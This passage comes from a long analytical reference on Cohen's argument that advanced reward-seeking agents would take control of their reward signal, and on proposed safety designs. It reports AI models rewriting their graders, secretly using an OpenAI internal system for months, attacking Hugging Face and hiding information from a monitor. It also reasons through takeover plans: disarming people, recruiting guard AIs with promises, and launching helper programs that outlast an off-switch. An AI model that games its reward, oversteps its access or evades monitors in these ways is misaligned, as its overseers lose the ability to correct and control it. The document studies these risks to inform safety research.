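When o3 replaced the program that judged it, the replacement affected only one task. METR describes no attempt by o3 to keep control of a scorer afterwards. The longest case of unauthorized control that Rogero describes involved an internal software system at OpenAI. Models used it without permission for more than two months, at first to pass messages to one another, and OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. Rogero does not say that the system supplied the models' reward.

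METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. This is loosely relevant to Assumptions 5 and 6, but starting a minimal rogue deployment is far easier than beating humanity in a contest over a reward signal.

None of these models has taken lasting control of its reward, but that is not much evidence against the 2022 argument either. A coding task ends when the model hands in its work, and controlling the scorer after that brings no more reward, so an agent with such a short horizon has no reason to defend its control. The argument requires a long horizon and overwhelming ability, and none of these models is known to have either. The 2024 paper addresses whether anyone could safely test an agent that had both.

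### Other explanations

METR suggests that a model may treat an evaluation as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge, especially in security tasks that call for hacking. On some tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating fit the user's intentions. METR tried to rule this out with the instruction about Alzheimer's research, and o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. But METR admits that the scenario was somewhat contrived and that o3 could probably tell.

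Language models might also cheat because they imitate people. They first learn to predict human writing, which includes many stories about people who cheat on tests, and a model that cheats might be continuing a familiar story. METR's comparison with people suggests that imitation isn't the whole explanation. METR paid people to do its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knows of one case in which someone cheated the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them. Even so, a model that did what people do on these tasks would not cheat on most runs of any of them. The rise in grader-following during o3's training also suggests that reinforcement learning is a cause, though only in that run.

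Some agents may have acted to help one another. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) notes that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack found agents joining it out of "a general inclination to help their peers". Some gave up their own scores to test techniques for the others. An agent that wanted only its own reward would have had no reason to do that unless it expected the others to return the favor. Cassel and colleagues think it is unclear whether the agents cared about one another or regarded the whole group as themselves.

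It is also unclear whether the problem gets worse as models improve, which matters because the 2022 argument is about agents far more capable than these. Rogero reports that Cursor found more reward hacking in more capable models, except OpenAI's, while a test called ImpossibleBench showed the same except in Anthropic's. Another test, SpecBench, showed less of it in more capable models. The tests differ in difficulty and in what they count as cheating, so the three results may conflict less than they seem to.

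Most of the tasks are also short. Højmark and colleagues relied mainly on small programming problems, which they say are quite unlike the long projects where a failure would matter most. They also found that models recalled the invented documents less reliably in more complex settings, so their method may work less well where people would most want to use it.

Every rate depends on what researchers detect. METR compared two of its detection methods on the same runs of an older model. Both caught the same two cases, but one also caught two that the other missed, and the other caught one that the first missed. METR therefore thinks its figures may be serious underestimates. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR was somewhat reassured that Sol cheated fairly openly and that OpenAI caught and reported it. But Apollo Research found that Sol mentioned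 being tested far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Sol may be worse at noticing tests, or it may notice them without writing that down.

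## From control of reward to human extinction

Cohen's agent would aim to keep its reward signal at the maximum far into the future, whereas the language models rewrote their scorers for a single task. The argument that the agent's goal would lead to human extinction depends on Assumptions 5 and 6 and on some unlisted premises.

### Whether a takeover exists to be found

Under Assumption 5, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably achieve anything that no conceivable theoretical argument rules out. No law of physics forbids lasting control of the reward signal against human opposition, so Cohen infers that some course of action would probably achieve it.

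He doesn't think the agent needs a body. IFLScience's *Google DeepMind Scientist's Paper Finds AI Existential Catastrophe Not Just Possible* describes an example that the 2022 article calls crude. The agent persuades a human helper to build or steal a robot, which then replaces the operator and enters high rewards. BroBible's *Oxford And Google Deepmind Researchers Claim AI Will ‘Likely’ Eliminate Humanity* quotes a second example, in which a secret helper swaps the operator's keyboard for a faulty one that reverses certain keys, so that the agent can experiment without anyone noticing.

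In his essay, Cohen also cites a role-playing game from 2002. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played an AI and tried to persuade people playing its operators to give him wider access, including the power to run any program. All three operators had believed that nothing he could say would sway them, but two gave in. Three games with nothing at stake are weak evidence about trained staff, but they suggest that people overestimate their own resistance to persuasion.

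The inference from "not ruled out" to "probably possible" is weaker than it seems. Suppose a hundred-digit password protects the reward system. An agent could in theory type the right digits, but intelligence doesn't help much in finding them. Assumption 5 is only that a winning plan exists. Cohen made a separate claim on Hear This Idea, that a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to discover such a plan. This is easier to believe for plans that work through persuasion or faulty software, where intelligence helps, than for plans that need luck.

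Assumption 6 says that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a suboptimal opponent at a game, if the game is winnable. Here the game is the contest over energy and infrastructure, which Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper* describes as zero-sum and "fatal" for humanity to lose. (DeepMind disowned the AI Magazine article, although Hutter also worked there.) A grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a much weaker player, and people start this game with control of the power stations, the weapons and the off-switch. "Sufficiently advanced" therefore has to mean good enough to overcome that head start.

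Cohen more or less accepts this. He writes that the assumption amounts to the claim that "dangerous AI", as he defines it, is a coherent concept. He says someone who finds the concept coherent should accept the assumption, even if they doubt that anyone will ever build such an AI. So Assumption 6 is close to true by definition and gives little information about any particular system. He gave only a 5 percent chance that it fails for even 1 percent of very advanced agents, and a 15 percent chance that Assumption 5 fails for at least 10 percent. When Hear This Idea asked whether the required ability might be out of practical reach, he called that extremely unlikely, though he thought reaching it could take another 80 years.

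### Why a small theft would not be enough

One interviewer suggested that the agent could seal its room, hold sheets of paper in front of the camera, and leave the rest of the world alone. Cohen replied that people would notice and shut it down, and that even if they didn't, a comet might hit the room. An agent trying to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever would have to deal with both threats. Cohen doubted that his argument would apply to agents too weak to take over the world, because visible tampering would be a poor way for them to collect reward.

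The earlier illustration of the paper test assumed that a failed attempt at control does the agent no harm. A failed takeover would presumably end its rewards for good. Suppose that honest work earns w a step, that people will retire the agent after K steps in any case, and that the agent counts N steps. A successful takeover brings 1 a step for all N steps, and a failed one brings nothing. If the chance of success is s, the agent expects w × K from honest work and s × N from the attempt, so it makes the attempt only if

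s > w × K / N

The numbers below are again this reference's own.

| Reward per step from honest work | Steps until people retire the agent | Steps the agent counts | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 70% |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 0.7 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 0.7 | 100 | 100 | 70% |

The ceiling on reward matters in the first two rows because an agent that already earns nearly 1, and expects to keep earning it, has almost nothing to gain from taking control and will not risk trying. Designers could try to exploit this by giving high rewards and keeping the agent in service. But the third row is more realistic for a long-term planner, since few organizations keep one program running for as long as such an agent might plan ahead. In that case, a 1 in 100 chance of success is enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

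Discounting, which means counting later rewards for progressively less, has much the same effect as the short horizon in the fourth row. If each step counts 1 percent less than the one before, the whole future is worth no more than 100 steps at full reward. Cohen agrees that an agent with a severe enough discount should not behave as he predicts. He says that maximizing average reward instead of total reward would not help, because the average over a long life comes close to 1 only if the agent's control lasts.

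### Agents that would rather change their own code

The interviewers argued most strongly that an agent clever enough to build a defense against comets could also rewrite its own program so that its reward always reads as the maximum, which would surely be easier.

Cohen answers that the agent judges plans with its current world-model. An agent that believes reward is the number the camera sees would expect no extra reward from a plan that changes the code and leaves the camera alone. An agent that believes reward is the value in a certain memory cell does have a reason to set that cell to its maximum. But it would also predict that people will find the altered computer the next day and turn it off. It would therefore also have to make sure that nobody could ever overwrite the cell, which again gives it a reason to take over.

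Other forms of self-alteration fail in the same way. One interviewer asked why the agent wouldn't delete its memory of low rewards. Cohen could not think of a world-model that fits the agent's past and in which forgetting brings more reward. The other interviewer asked whether the agent might repair itself so that it cared about the magic box again. Cohen replied that an agent can't raise its expected reward by forcing itself to drop a hypothesis that its observations support, since the hypothesis might be right.

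These replies work for an agent that actually scores plans with its current model. A system whose habits came from training might accidentally make a change that its own planning would have rejected. People would then have to deal with a malfunctioning system rather than one trying to take control.

### Comets, energy and food

Cohen argues that once the agent has control of its reward, it will keep strengthening that control. For example, he says that an agent able to raise its chance of maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ will do so. This is a gain of nine chances in ten million, but with one reward a second and nothing after a failure, it is worth about 28 million expected rewards. The limit on each reward does not stop this, because the probability of keeping control never quite reaches 1.

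The agent could always use more energy to make its control of reward a little safer from asteroids, cosmic rays or people. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would be competing with the agent "for every joule of usable energy on Earth", some of which people need to grow food.

Tiny gains determine what the agent does only if nothing offsets them. Cohen said that people intuitively feel that spending energy is bad, but that it is unclear how anyone would build this into an agent. If the designers subtract a penalty for energy use from the reward signal, an agent that controls the signal escapes the penalty. If they write the penalty into the program's own accounting, the agent can set up a second program to spend the energy instead.

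Cohen's explanation of why an agent would leave its code alone suggests another reason it might limit its expansion. He said that when an agent is all but certain of maximal reward forever, doing things that have never been done before becomes a worse idea, because something might go wrong. Covering the planet in defenses would be one of those things. The agent should expand only while each new project removes more risk than it adds, and it isn't obvious that this would stay true until no farmland was left.

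The small size of the gain also poses a difficulty for the argument, because an agent that cares about nine chances in ten million must care about every hypothesis with a similar weight. These include the distal model, on which wrecking the world lowers its reward. Take the agent that started at 9 to 1 in favor of that model, and whose odds fell by a factor of 1,000 with each paper test. Suppose it would cut the number on the box from 0.7 to 0 by taking the last of people's energy. After one test, it still expects to lose about 0.006 a step by doing so, which is thousands of times more than the 0.0000009 it gains in security. After two tests, the expected loss is still about seven times the gain, and only after a third is the gain larger. Three paper tests are easy to run, so this does not save people in the magic box story. But the agent must also reduce every other hypothesis on which people's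 survival matters to the same tiny weight, and no experiment can refute some of these in advance, such as the hypothesis that the designers have arranged a hidden penalty for later.

People who can still fight back pose a much larger risk to the agent than a comet does, so the case for disarming them doesn't depend on such small numbers. The article says that one good way for an agent to keep control is to "eliminate potential threats" and "use all available energy" to secure its computer, in a passage Tangermann quotes in *Google and Oxford Scientists Publish Paper Claiming AI Will "Likely" Annihilate Humankind*. The agent could remove a threat by killing people, but taking away their weapons, computers and power stations might be enough. To argue that it would kill people who were already helpless, Cohen relies mostly on its use of energy, where the gains are smallest. He seems aware that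 this argument depends on scarcity. In an interview Tangermann quotes, he said that with infinite resources he would be "extremely uncertain about what would happen".

### Other agents as guards or rivals

Cohen doubts that using other AI systems as guards would stop such an agent. He thinks guards no more capable than people would make little difference. Guards far more capable than people would want to take over their own reward signals if they too planned over the long term for reward. The strongest agent could tell them that it was about to launch a helper program, which would take over the world and keep everyone's reward at the maximum. "This isn't complicated game theory," he said, because the offer gives each guard all it wants in return for not raising a fuss. Adding more layers of guards would not help, since each layer would accept the same offer.

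Cohen says little about whether the guards should believe the leader's promise. Protecting another agent's reward takes energy that the strongest agent could use for itself, and a guard left running is a potential threat. On Cohen's account, the leader therefore has a reason to break its promise once it has won, and a capable guard would foresee this. By the formula above, a guard that expects to earn 0.7 a step from people over its whole planning horizon should keep quiet only if it thinks the chance that the promise will be kept is above 70 percent. The offer is more attractive to a guard that expects people to retire it soon, or if the takeover would succeed whatever the guard did. But if success depends on the guards' silence, designers can also make them offers to stay loyal.

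Cohen expects two equally advanced agents to cooperate with each other and exclude people. Most of what either would build is useful to both. For example, a system for deflecting comets protects two computers as well as it protects one. Fighting would put both at far greater risk than sharing.

An interviewer then proposed giving one agent the goal of thwarting the other. Cohen compared this to having two people shoot basketballs at the same hoop from opposite sides and hoping the balls collide above it every time, when the first slip by one lets the other score. If both agents act on the world by talking to people, the one that convinces its listener that the other can't be trusted wins.

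His essay makes a related point about AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. If rivalry had an independent 80 percent chance of keeping both systems in check in each run, it would do so for ten runs in a row only about 11 percent of the time. Cohen would prefer a method with a 20 percent chance of always being safe.

The interviewer also noted that large, capable groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that it is very hard. He did not expect a standoff before a disaster, with two giants each holding part of the world's infrastructure and neither able to dislodge the other.

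Even a lasting balance among competing AIs might not protect people. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, describes a future with many AIs whose goals conflict with one another and often with ours, in which physical resources determine which kinds become dominant. The rivals that stopped human conquerors also needed farmland, but competing machines could check one another for centuries without having any use for farmland.

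### Whether the six assumptions are enough

Tangermann quotes the article's conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent would "likely intervene in the provision of goal-information, with catastrophic consequences". One reader of Cohen's essay wrote that he could follow the argument as far as the intervention, but did not see how the catastrophe followed from the six assumptions alone. Cohen's reply did not address this.

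Even if we grant the conditions that define the agent, the argument is missing two premises. The agent must choose its actions in order to get reward, which Turner disputes for trained systems, and it must be able to find a winning plan as well as have one available. If those premises and Assumptions 5 and 6 hold, people would permanently lose control of their future, which many researchers already count as an existential catastrophe.

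Control of reward leads to human extinction only if three more conditions hold. Extra energy must keep lowering the agent's risk until none is left for people, usable energy must be scarce, and the agent must give almost no weight to any hypothesis on which people's survival affects its reward. Cohen argues for the first two in his interviews and articles. He does not state the third, which is the hardest to support because it concerns how an agent treats very small probabilities.

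### The 39 percent

The Future Fund had asked how likely an existential catastrophe from AI is if people develop artificial general intelligence by 2070. Cohen took the question to cover catastrophes at any later date, so his estimate allows for any length of time between human-level AI and something able to take over the world. He listed the ways people could survive, gave each a probability, and added them up.

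| How people survive | Probability |
|---|---|
| Governments ban the dangerous agents everywhere that matters, and enforce the ban | 20% |
| A group stops everyone else by surveillance or force, using weapons, spyware or AI below the dangerous level | 15% |
| A group does this with a dangerously advanced AI that breaks at least one assumption | 13% |
| Fewer than ten careless operators ever run such an agent, though no law or group prevents it | 3% |
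| Careless operators do run such agents, but every one of the agents happens to break an assumption | 10% |
| Total | 61% |

That leaves at least 39 percent for catastrophe. These figures, like those for the separate assumptions, are deliberately optimistic. He chose numbers he was willing to defend against someone more hopeful. For example, he put the chance that any group tries to police the world's programmers at 35 percent, although he doubted that any existing organization has the ambition. Together, the 15 and 13 percent for success imply that four in five such attempts would work.

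Adding the figures also makes catastrophe look less likely, because it treats the paths as if no two could occur together. If they were independent, the chance that at least one occurs would be about 48 percent, which leaves 52 percent for catastrophe. He did not count other dangers, such as an agent to which his argument doesn't apply but which seeks power because of a flaw in its training.

Cohen's estimate isn't generous in one respect. It counts every future outside the table as a catastrophe, because he takes the 2022 article to show that people would not survive. But the article claims only that catastrophe is likely, and the step to extinction needs the further premises above. The futures outside the table total 39 percent, so his essay's headline claim of a risk above 35 percent holds only if people die out in at least nine in ten of them. He could answer that many operators will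 run such agents and that one disaster is enough. This helps if a premise fails for some agents independently of others, but not if it is wrong for all of them, for instance if the last joule of energy is never worth taking.

A commenter noticed that Cohen had reversed the usual method. Forecasters often list the steps that lead to disaster and multiply their probabilities. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* does this for six steps, from 65 percent for the first to 95 percent for the last, and gets 30 percent for a catastrophe by 2070. That method counts any future the forecaster didn't think of as survival unless the forecaster adjusts for it, as the reviewer did by guessing 35 to 40 percent for catastrophes of every kind. Cohen's method counts such futures as extinction. Part of the gap between two such estimates can therefore come from how they treat unforeseen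 futures rather than from any disagreement about AI.

A commenter objected to the 20 percent for laws. Cohen had estimated the chances that various governments would outlaw dangerous agents, including 60 percent for the United States, 75 percent for China and 90 percent for the European Union. He also gave a 50 percent chance that Schmidhuber would find nowhere he wanted to live where such work was legal, or would retire before he could succeed. The commenter found the 90 and 50 percent figures close to contradictory. As he read them, Schmidhuber had an even chance of building such an agent within about 20 years if no law stopped him, so the European Union would have to be almost certain to act within about ten.

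Cohen replied that his real figure for the European Union was much lower than 90 percent, and that the item about Schmidhuber concerned what the law would allow him to do, not whether he would succeed. If no attractive country permits the work, the European Union has almost certainly banned it, so the first can be less likely than the second without contradiction. That is correct for the legal part of the item, but he didn't address the clause about retirement, which does depend on timing.

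How the national figures combine matters more. Cohen listed thirteen conditions and gave a 30 percent chance that all of them hold, then lowered it to 20 percent to allow for weak enforcement. If the conditions were independent, the chance that all thirteen hold would be about 1 in 1,000. He wrote that they "could hopefully be highly correlated", so his estimate depends on governments acting together. If laws had a 5 percent chance of preventing catastrophe instead of 20, his minimum probability of catastrophe would rise from 39 to 54 percent.

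## Agents built to break one of the assumptions

Cohen put the chance of survival at 61%, and 13 of those percentage points depend on a group building a dangerously advanced AI that breaks at least one of his assumptions. He told Hear This Idea that designing idealized agents of this kind was the most promising source of new ideas in AI safety. Most proposals he had read instead tried to give the agent better information about its goal, or put a check on an agent that would still take control of its reward if it could.

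### Inferring the goal from what people do

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same world, and the machine tries to bring about what the person wants although nobody has told it what that is. It has to work out the goal from the person's choices, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. For each goal the person might have, the machine calculates

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

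If the person walks past the tea and makes coffee, the machine raises its estimate of the probability that the person's goals favor coffee. There is no reward signal for the machine to take control of.

But the person's actions still have to reach the machine, perhaps as a video or a log of keystrokes. Cohen said on Hear This Idea that two explanations would again fit everything the machine had seen. In the distal explanation, the person chose those actions for the good they would do. In the proximal one, the person chose them so that human-like actions would be recorded in the machine. Every recorded action had that result, so the record contains no evidence against the proximal explanation. A machine that adopted the proximal goal would take over its own hardware to keep human-like actions arriving. Cohen thought it would also have a reason to test the two explanations, though the test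 would differ from the one with the paper.

He allowed that the machine might be more likely to dismiss the proximal explanation here than in the case of reward. He could have conceded more, because this hypothesis is about human motives rather than wiring, and a machine that knew much about people would know that they rarely make coffee in order to have it recorded. That makes Assumption 3 harder to defend. It is easier to defend when developers pay people to demonstrate tasks, because those people do act so that the recording will show the right actions.

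### Scoring plans with the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues proposed a different remedy in their 2021 paper on reward tampering. Suppose the diamonds and rocks in the goal area of their grid world earn the agent 2 per step, ten steps remain, and the agent can spend the first step rewriting the reward program to return 100 at each later step. An agent that expects each step to be scored by whatever program is in place at that step predicts a total of 2 + 9 × 100 = 902 if it rewrites the program and 20 if it leaves the program alone. Their agent instead scores every possible future with its current program. Rewriting the program adds no diamonds, so that plan scores at most 20, no better than leaving the program alone.

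The agent could still feed the reward program false information. To prevent this, the program evaluates the state of the world that the agent's world-model predicts, instead of the agent's sensor data. Taping a photograph of diamonds over the camera would not add any diamonds to the predicted world.

Cohen disputes both parts. He calls tampering with the program a phantom problem for agents that plan with a world-model. If designers write the reward function into such an agent, the agent has no need to represent that function as an object its actions could change, so it would never plan to change the function. He accepts that feeding the program a false picture is a real problem, but says the proposed cure works only in a known environment, such as a grid of diamonds and rocks, where designers can write a perfect world-model by hand. Nobody can do this for the real world, and if the reward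 program has to read observations instead, the agent has a reason to create helper programs that gain power and supply whichever observations score highest.

In his second reply, he demands more than the solution requires. An agent could learn its own world-model if the designers could find the part that represents diamonds. In a large neural network they would probably have to teach the concept with labelled examples, and the agent might then learn "diamond" to mean whatever makes a person press the key for "diamond". So the dispute depends on whether people can attach a goal to a learned model without sending the agent signals about it. Cohen has not shown that this is impossible, and the grid world doesn't show that it can be done.

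He is more hopeful about another of Everitt's designs, from a 2018 thesis. This agent estimates what rewards it would have seen if it had followed some policy known to be safe, and judges its plans by the beliefs it would have formed from those rewards. The safe policy never puts paper in front of the camera, so the odds between the distal and proximal models never change. Like the agent that stops seeing reward, it would pursue a weighted average of the two. But once it starts acting usefully, it permanently loses the chance to learn some facts about its goal.

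### Checks on an agent that still wants control

Some proposals rely on people to stop the agent and leave its aims unchanged. A person could approve each action in advance, but Cohen answers that an agent trying to gain power would already have to act in ways that look innocent, so needing approval barely makes this harder. An off-switch fails for a similar reason. Designers can make an agent plan as if nobody will press the switch, so that it has no reason to guard the switch. But it could still launch a helper program for another reason, such as the risk that someone unplugs it, and the helper would keep running after people switched the agent off.

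Other researchers have tried penalizing agents for having a large effect on the world. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues reward the agent for keeping a safe starting state within reach. Cohen points out that the agent can best protect its access to that state by controlling everything that might block it. Turner and colleagues penalize changes in the agent's own power, and Cohen expects the agent to respond by building a helper that takes over the world while holding the first agent's power steady.

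He sees more value in tools that read an agent's predictions. If the designers never give a reward above 0.9 and the agent's world-model predicts a long run of 1s, the agent must expect to have taken control. Designers who treat that prediction as an alarm and shut the agent down lose an expensive computer, but they can try again with another design. If they instead make the agent choose only plans that don't set off the alarm, it still has a reason to take control, and will give itself as much reward as it can without setting off the alarm.

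### Shortening the horizon

Assumption 4 can fail for a myopic agent, which cares only about reward in the near future. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to improve its next hour. He worries more about how designers would enforce the one-hour limit. If a clock determines when reward stops counting, an agent might get more reward by disabling the clock, so the safe horizon depends on how long that would take.

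Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's design combines a short horizon with a sealed room. The agent acts only by showing text to the operator inside, and sensors end the episode if anything threatens the seal. If engineers could show that nothing the agent does can affect the outside before the episode ends, Assumption 5 would fail. The agent might flatter or deceive the operator to get higher ratings, but it would gain nothing by sending the operator on an errand, because the results would come too late to affect its reward. It can still learn from every earlier episode, since the short horizon limits only which future rewards it pursues. But the agent is useful only through what the operator understands and carries out of the room. Cohen calls the arrangement "a bit of an ordeal" and doubts that many developers would adopt it without regulation.

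Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, kept the short horizon and dropped the room. Their method, from Google DeepMind, trains an agent to maximize

immediate reward + approval

for each action separately. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer does the long-term planning, and the agent learns only plans that the overseer expects to be good.

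In one of their experiments, a Gemini language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program to pass them. It earns reward for tests that are correct, whether or not they cover the problem well. These made-up numbers show the difference between the two kinds of training:

| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the program | Ordinary total | Overseer's approval | MONA total for writing the tests |
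|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Ordinary training favors easy tests because they make the next step easier, while MONA favors thorough ones. Even if the overseer approved both equally, MONA would not favor the easy tests.

Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, so it scored high on its own tests and low on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA models earned lower measured rewards but did much better on the held-back tests. In a second experiment, ordinary training taught a model reviewing loan applications to hide the applicant's nationality in its notes, where a monitor wouldn't find it. In the third, which is closest to the 2022 argument, an agent in a small grid world had to score with one block while a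 camera watched, and ordinary training taught it to obstruct the camera and score twice. MONA prevented these tricks in all three experiments.

They also prove, using the same kind of causal diagram as Everitt and colleagues, that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present reward and approval but not later ones. The agent can still gain by deceiving the overseer in a single step. The method fails if the approval depends on how the action turned out, because the agent can then gain again by arranging a result in advance. The method also removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning, so a model that acquired a long-term goal in some other way could still pursue it.

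MONA agents can't learn a brilliant plan that no overseer would recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which top players took for a blunder. They advised against using MONA to train the systems of January 2025 because the harm those systems could do was limited, but eighteen months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

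### Expecting the worst

The pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter designed in 2020 considers several world-models that fit its experience and judges each plan by the lowest reward that any of them predicts. Here is how it would view the paper test, with ordinary work earning 0.7 a step:

| World-model | Keep working | Hold up the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Distal | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Proximal | 0.7 | 1 |
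| Interference leads to shutdown | 0.7 | 0 |
| Lowest prediction | 0.7 | 0 |

In the earlier illustration, an ordinary planner skipped the test only if it thought the chance of shutdown was above about 4 percent. The pessimist skips it however small that chance is, as long as the shutdown model is still one it considers. It refuses information that would be worth having, so Assumption 2 fails.

Such an agent would rarely try anything new by itself. When every plan looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act, and over time it learns that the mentor's actions don't end in disaster. Cohen and Hutter prove that it eventually does about as well as the mentor or better, while asking for help less and less often.

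An imitator could also match its mentor, so the design is worth using only if the agent clearly surpasses its mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove this for one toy case and otherwise rely on informal arguments. The only stronger guarantee anyone had proved for general environments was that an agent eventually acts optimally, but this requires endless exploration, which destroys or incapacitates the agent.

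Cohen told the Hear This Idea podcast that he had been stuck on a practical version, but that Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes had independently built one, called RAMBO. It trains two neural networks against each other. One is trained to choose actions that bring high reward, and the other changes the world-model to make that reward as low as the recorded data allow. Cohen thought a much larger version might plausibly be both safe and superhuman. The tests he described used fixed datasets, so they don't show what such a system would do if it could reach the equipment that delivers its reward.

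### Copying people

Cohen said on the same podcast that ideally nobody would try his other suggestions and everyone would stick with imitation learning. An imitation learner predicts what a person would do in its situation and does that. It doesn't choose actions to reach a goal, so the 2022 argument doesn't cover it.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, also published in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced AI trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitator, which an advanced one should not be. They answer six counterarguments, most of which involve some part of the imitator pursuing its own goal.

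Yudkowsky suggests that an imitator may contain a part that chooses what to think about to make predictions more accurate, and that this part might seek the world's resources to do so better. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part would first need a world-model in which its choices affect the world. Until then, its choices have visibly affected only the calculation it belongs to, so it has no evidence to favor that model over a simpler one in which they affect nothing else.

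This reasoning, which also protects a chess program, seems to conflict with Cohen's claim that an agent with a detailed model of Earth can easily represent the proximal model. Cohen and Hutter grant that the part inside the imitator may know a lot about Earth, since that knowledge helps predict people. But the 2022 agent acts on Earth and sees the results, so its model already connects its actions to things there. The part inside the imitator would have to add that connection without ever having seen it.

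The best-known of the six arguments is adapted from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In this scenario, training produces a network containing a part with its own goal. That part realizes that training will change it if it imitates badly, so it imitates well until training ends and then pursues the goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training this part does nothing useful except pass along the work of whatever part does the imitating. Training adjusts the network to predict better, so it would probably turn the idle part to some other use. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

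Cohen and Hutter claim only that imitators of people would probably not cause extinction. A commenter objected that nobody has data on what a person with total power over humanity would do, and that some people would surely use it to rule everyone else. Another reader replied that few of those people would want extinction, since nobody would be left to praise them. This reply defends Cohen and Hutter's claim, but a faithful copy of an ambitious person might still be dangerous in other ways.

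The main drawback of imitation is that it limits ability. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to be more skilled than the people it copies. The paper suggests instead asking a model to predict what people would write in some hypothetical situation. The model might then produce better work than anyone it had seen, but not better than any conceivable human could.

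### Doing better than people without straying far

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization, which tries to raise that ceiling a little. The agent samples from the actions a person might take, but only from the best-scoring part of that range, such as the top tenth. If a person would take a disastrous action one time in 10¹⁵, an agent that samples from the top trillionth has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking it. The agent would not run the test with the paper and the camera unless a person might, so Cohen counts quantilization as breaking Assumption 2. He worries that it may not allow very advanced abilities.

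He also found a flaw when the copy is imperfect. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor can't be sure what a person would do, so it might assign a one-in-a-million chance to a plan that no person would choose. The one-in-a-trillion quantilizer picks from the best trillionth of the possibilities, so that plan, if it scores high enough, can fill the whole range, and the agent then simply maximizes reward.

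Developers of language models use a related method, the penalty for straying from imitation that Cohen gave as one reason Assumption 2 might fail. The usual measure of how far an agent has moved from the original text predictor is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(agent ‖ predictor) = Σ P_agent(a) × log [P_agent(a) / P_predictor(a)]

where the sum runs over possible actions a. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An agent that always does something to which the predictor gives 1 chance in 22,000 is about 10 nats away.

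*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this may fail to constrain an advanced agent. Suppose a person would never take some action, but the predictor assigns it a probability of one in a million. If the agent matches the predictor exactly, its distance from the predictor is zero, but its distance from the person is infinite.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that weighs hypotheses by how short they are. For any simple event that has never happened, one hypothesis is that people will behave as usual until it happens and then do whatever brings the most reward. This hypothesis has fit the record perfectly so far, so if it takes 30 more bits to describe than the ordinary hypothesis, the predictor must still give it about a billionth as much weight. The agent can wait for the event and then act on this hypothesis, for a total penalty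 of at most about 30 bits, or 21 nats, however long it acts afterwards. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior also relies on a hypothesis that evidence can't count against until something new happens.

More training data helps very little. As the record grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened gets more complex, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unrecorded road conditions even after companies have collected enormous amounts of data.

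They then tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model from 2023. The agent played a teacher, and a second program rated how positive the student's replies were. Higher ratings earned the agent more reward, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent used much of it early on to start saying nothing. The student fell silent too, and the agent could then keep earning 0.5 per reply while using almost no more of its budget. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, its behavior changed in the same direction but less completely.

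GPT-3.5, acting as judge, chose the original model's conversations over the 10-nat agents' about 85 percent of the time, and over the 20-nat agents' about 89 percent. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the budget, silence stayed about as common with 10 nats and became more common with 20. They conclude that developers should limit the total divergence rather than the divergence per word.

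The experiment shows that an agent can push a predictor into simple behavior unlike a human's with little penalty. The theorem also requires that behavior earning nearly the highest possible reward is usually simple, which the experiment doesn't show. Silence was the best way to earn reward, but that isn't why it was simple. The agent also had nothing to tamper with, so no catastrophe followed.

Their remedy uses the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any model gives it. If three models give the usual action 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and a strange one 0.001, 0 and 0.002, the imitator gives them 0.8 and 0. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. With high probability, one of its models is correct, in which case it never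 makes an action more likely than the person would. An agent that stays within 10 nats of this imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person.

The imitator asks less and less often, and its probability of asking exceeds 10 percent only a finite number of times. But no one knows how to compute even a good approximation of the imitator, so Cohen and colleagues could not test the remedy. They aim for a "decently-superhuman" system that avoids catastrophe, and accept that it will not perform as well as possible.

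### A system that only answers questions

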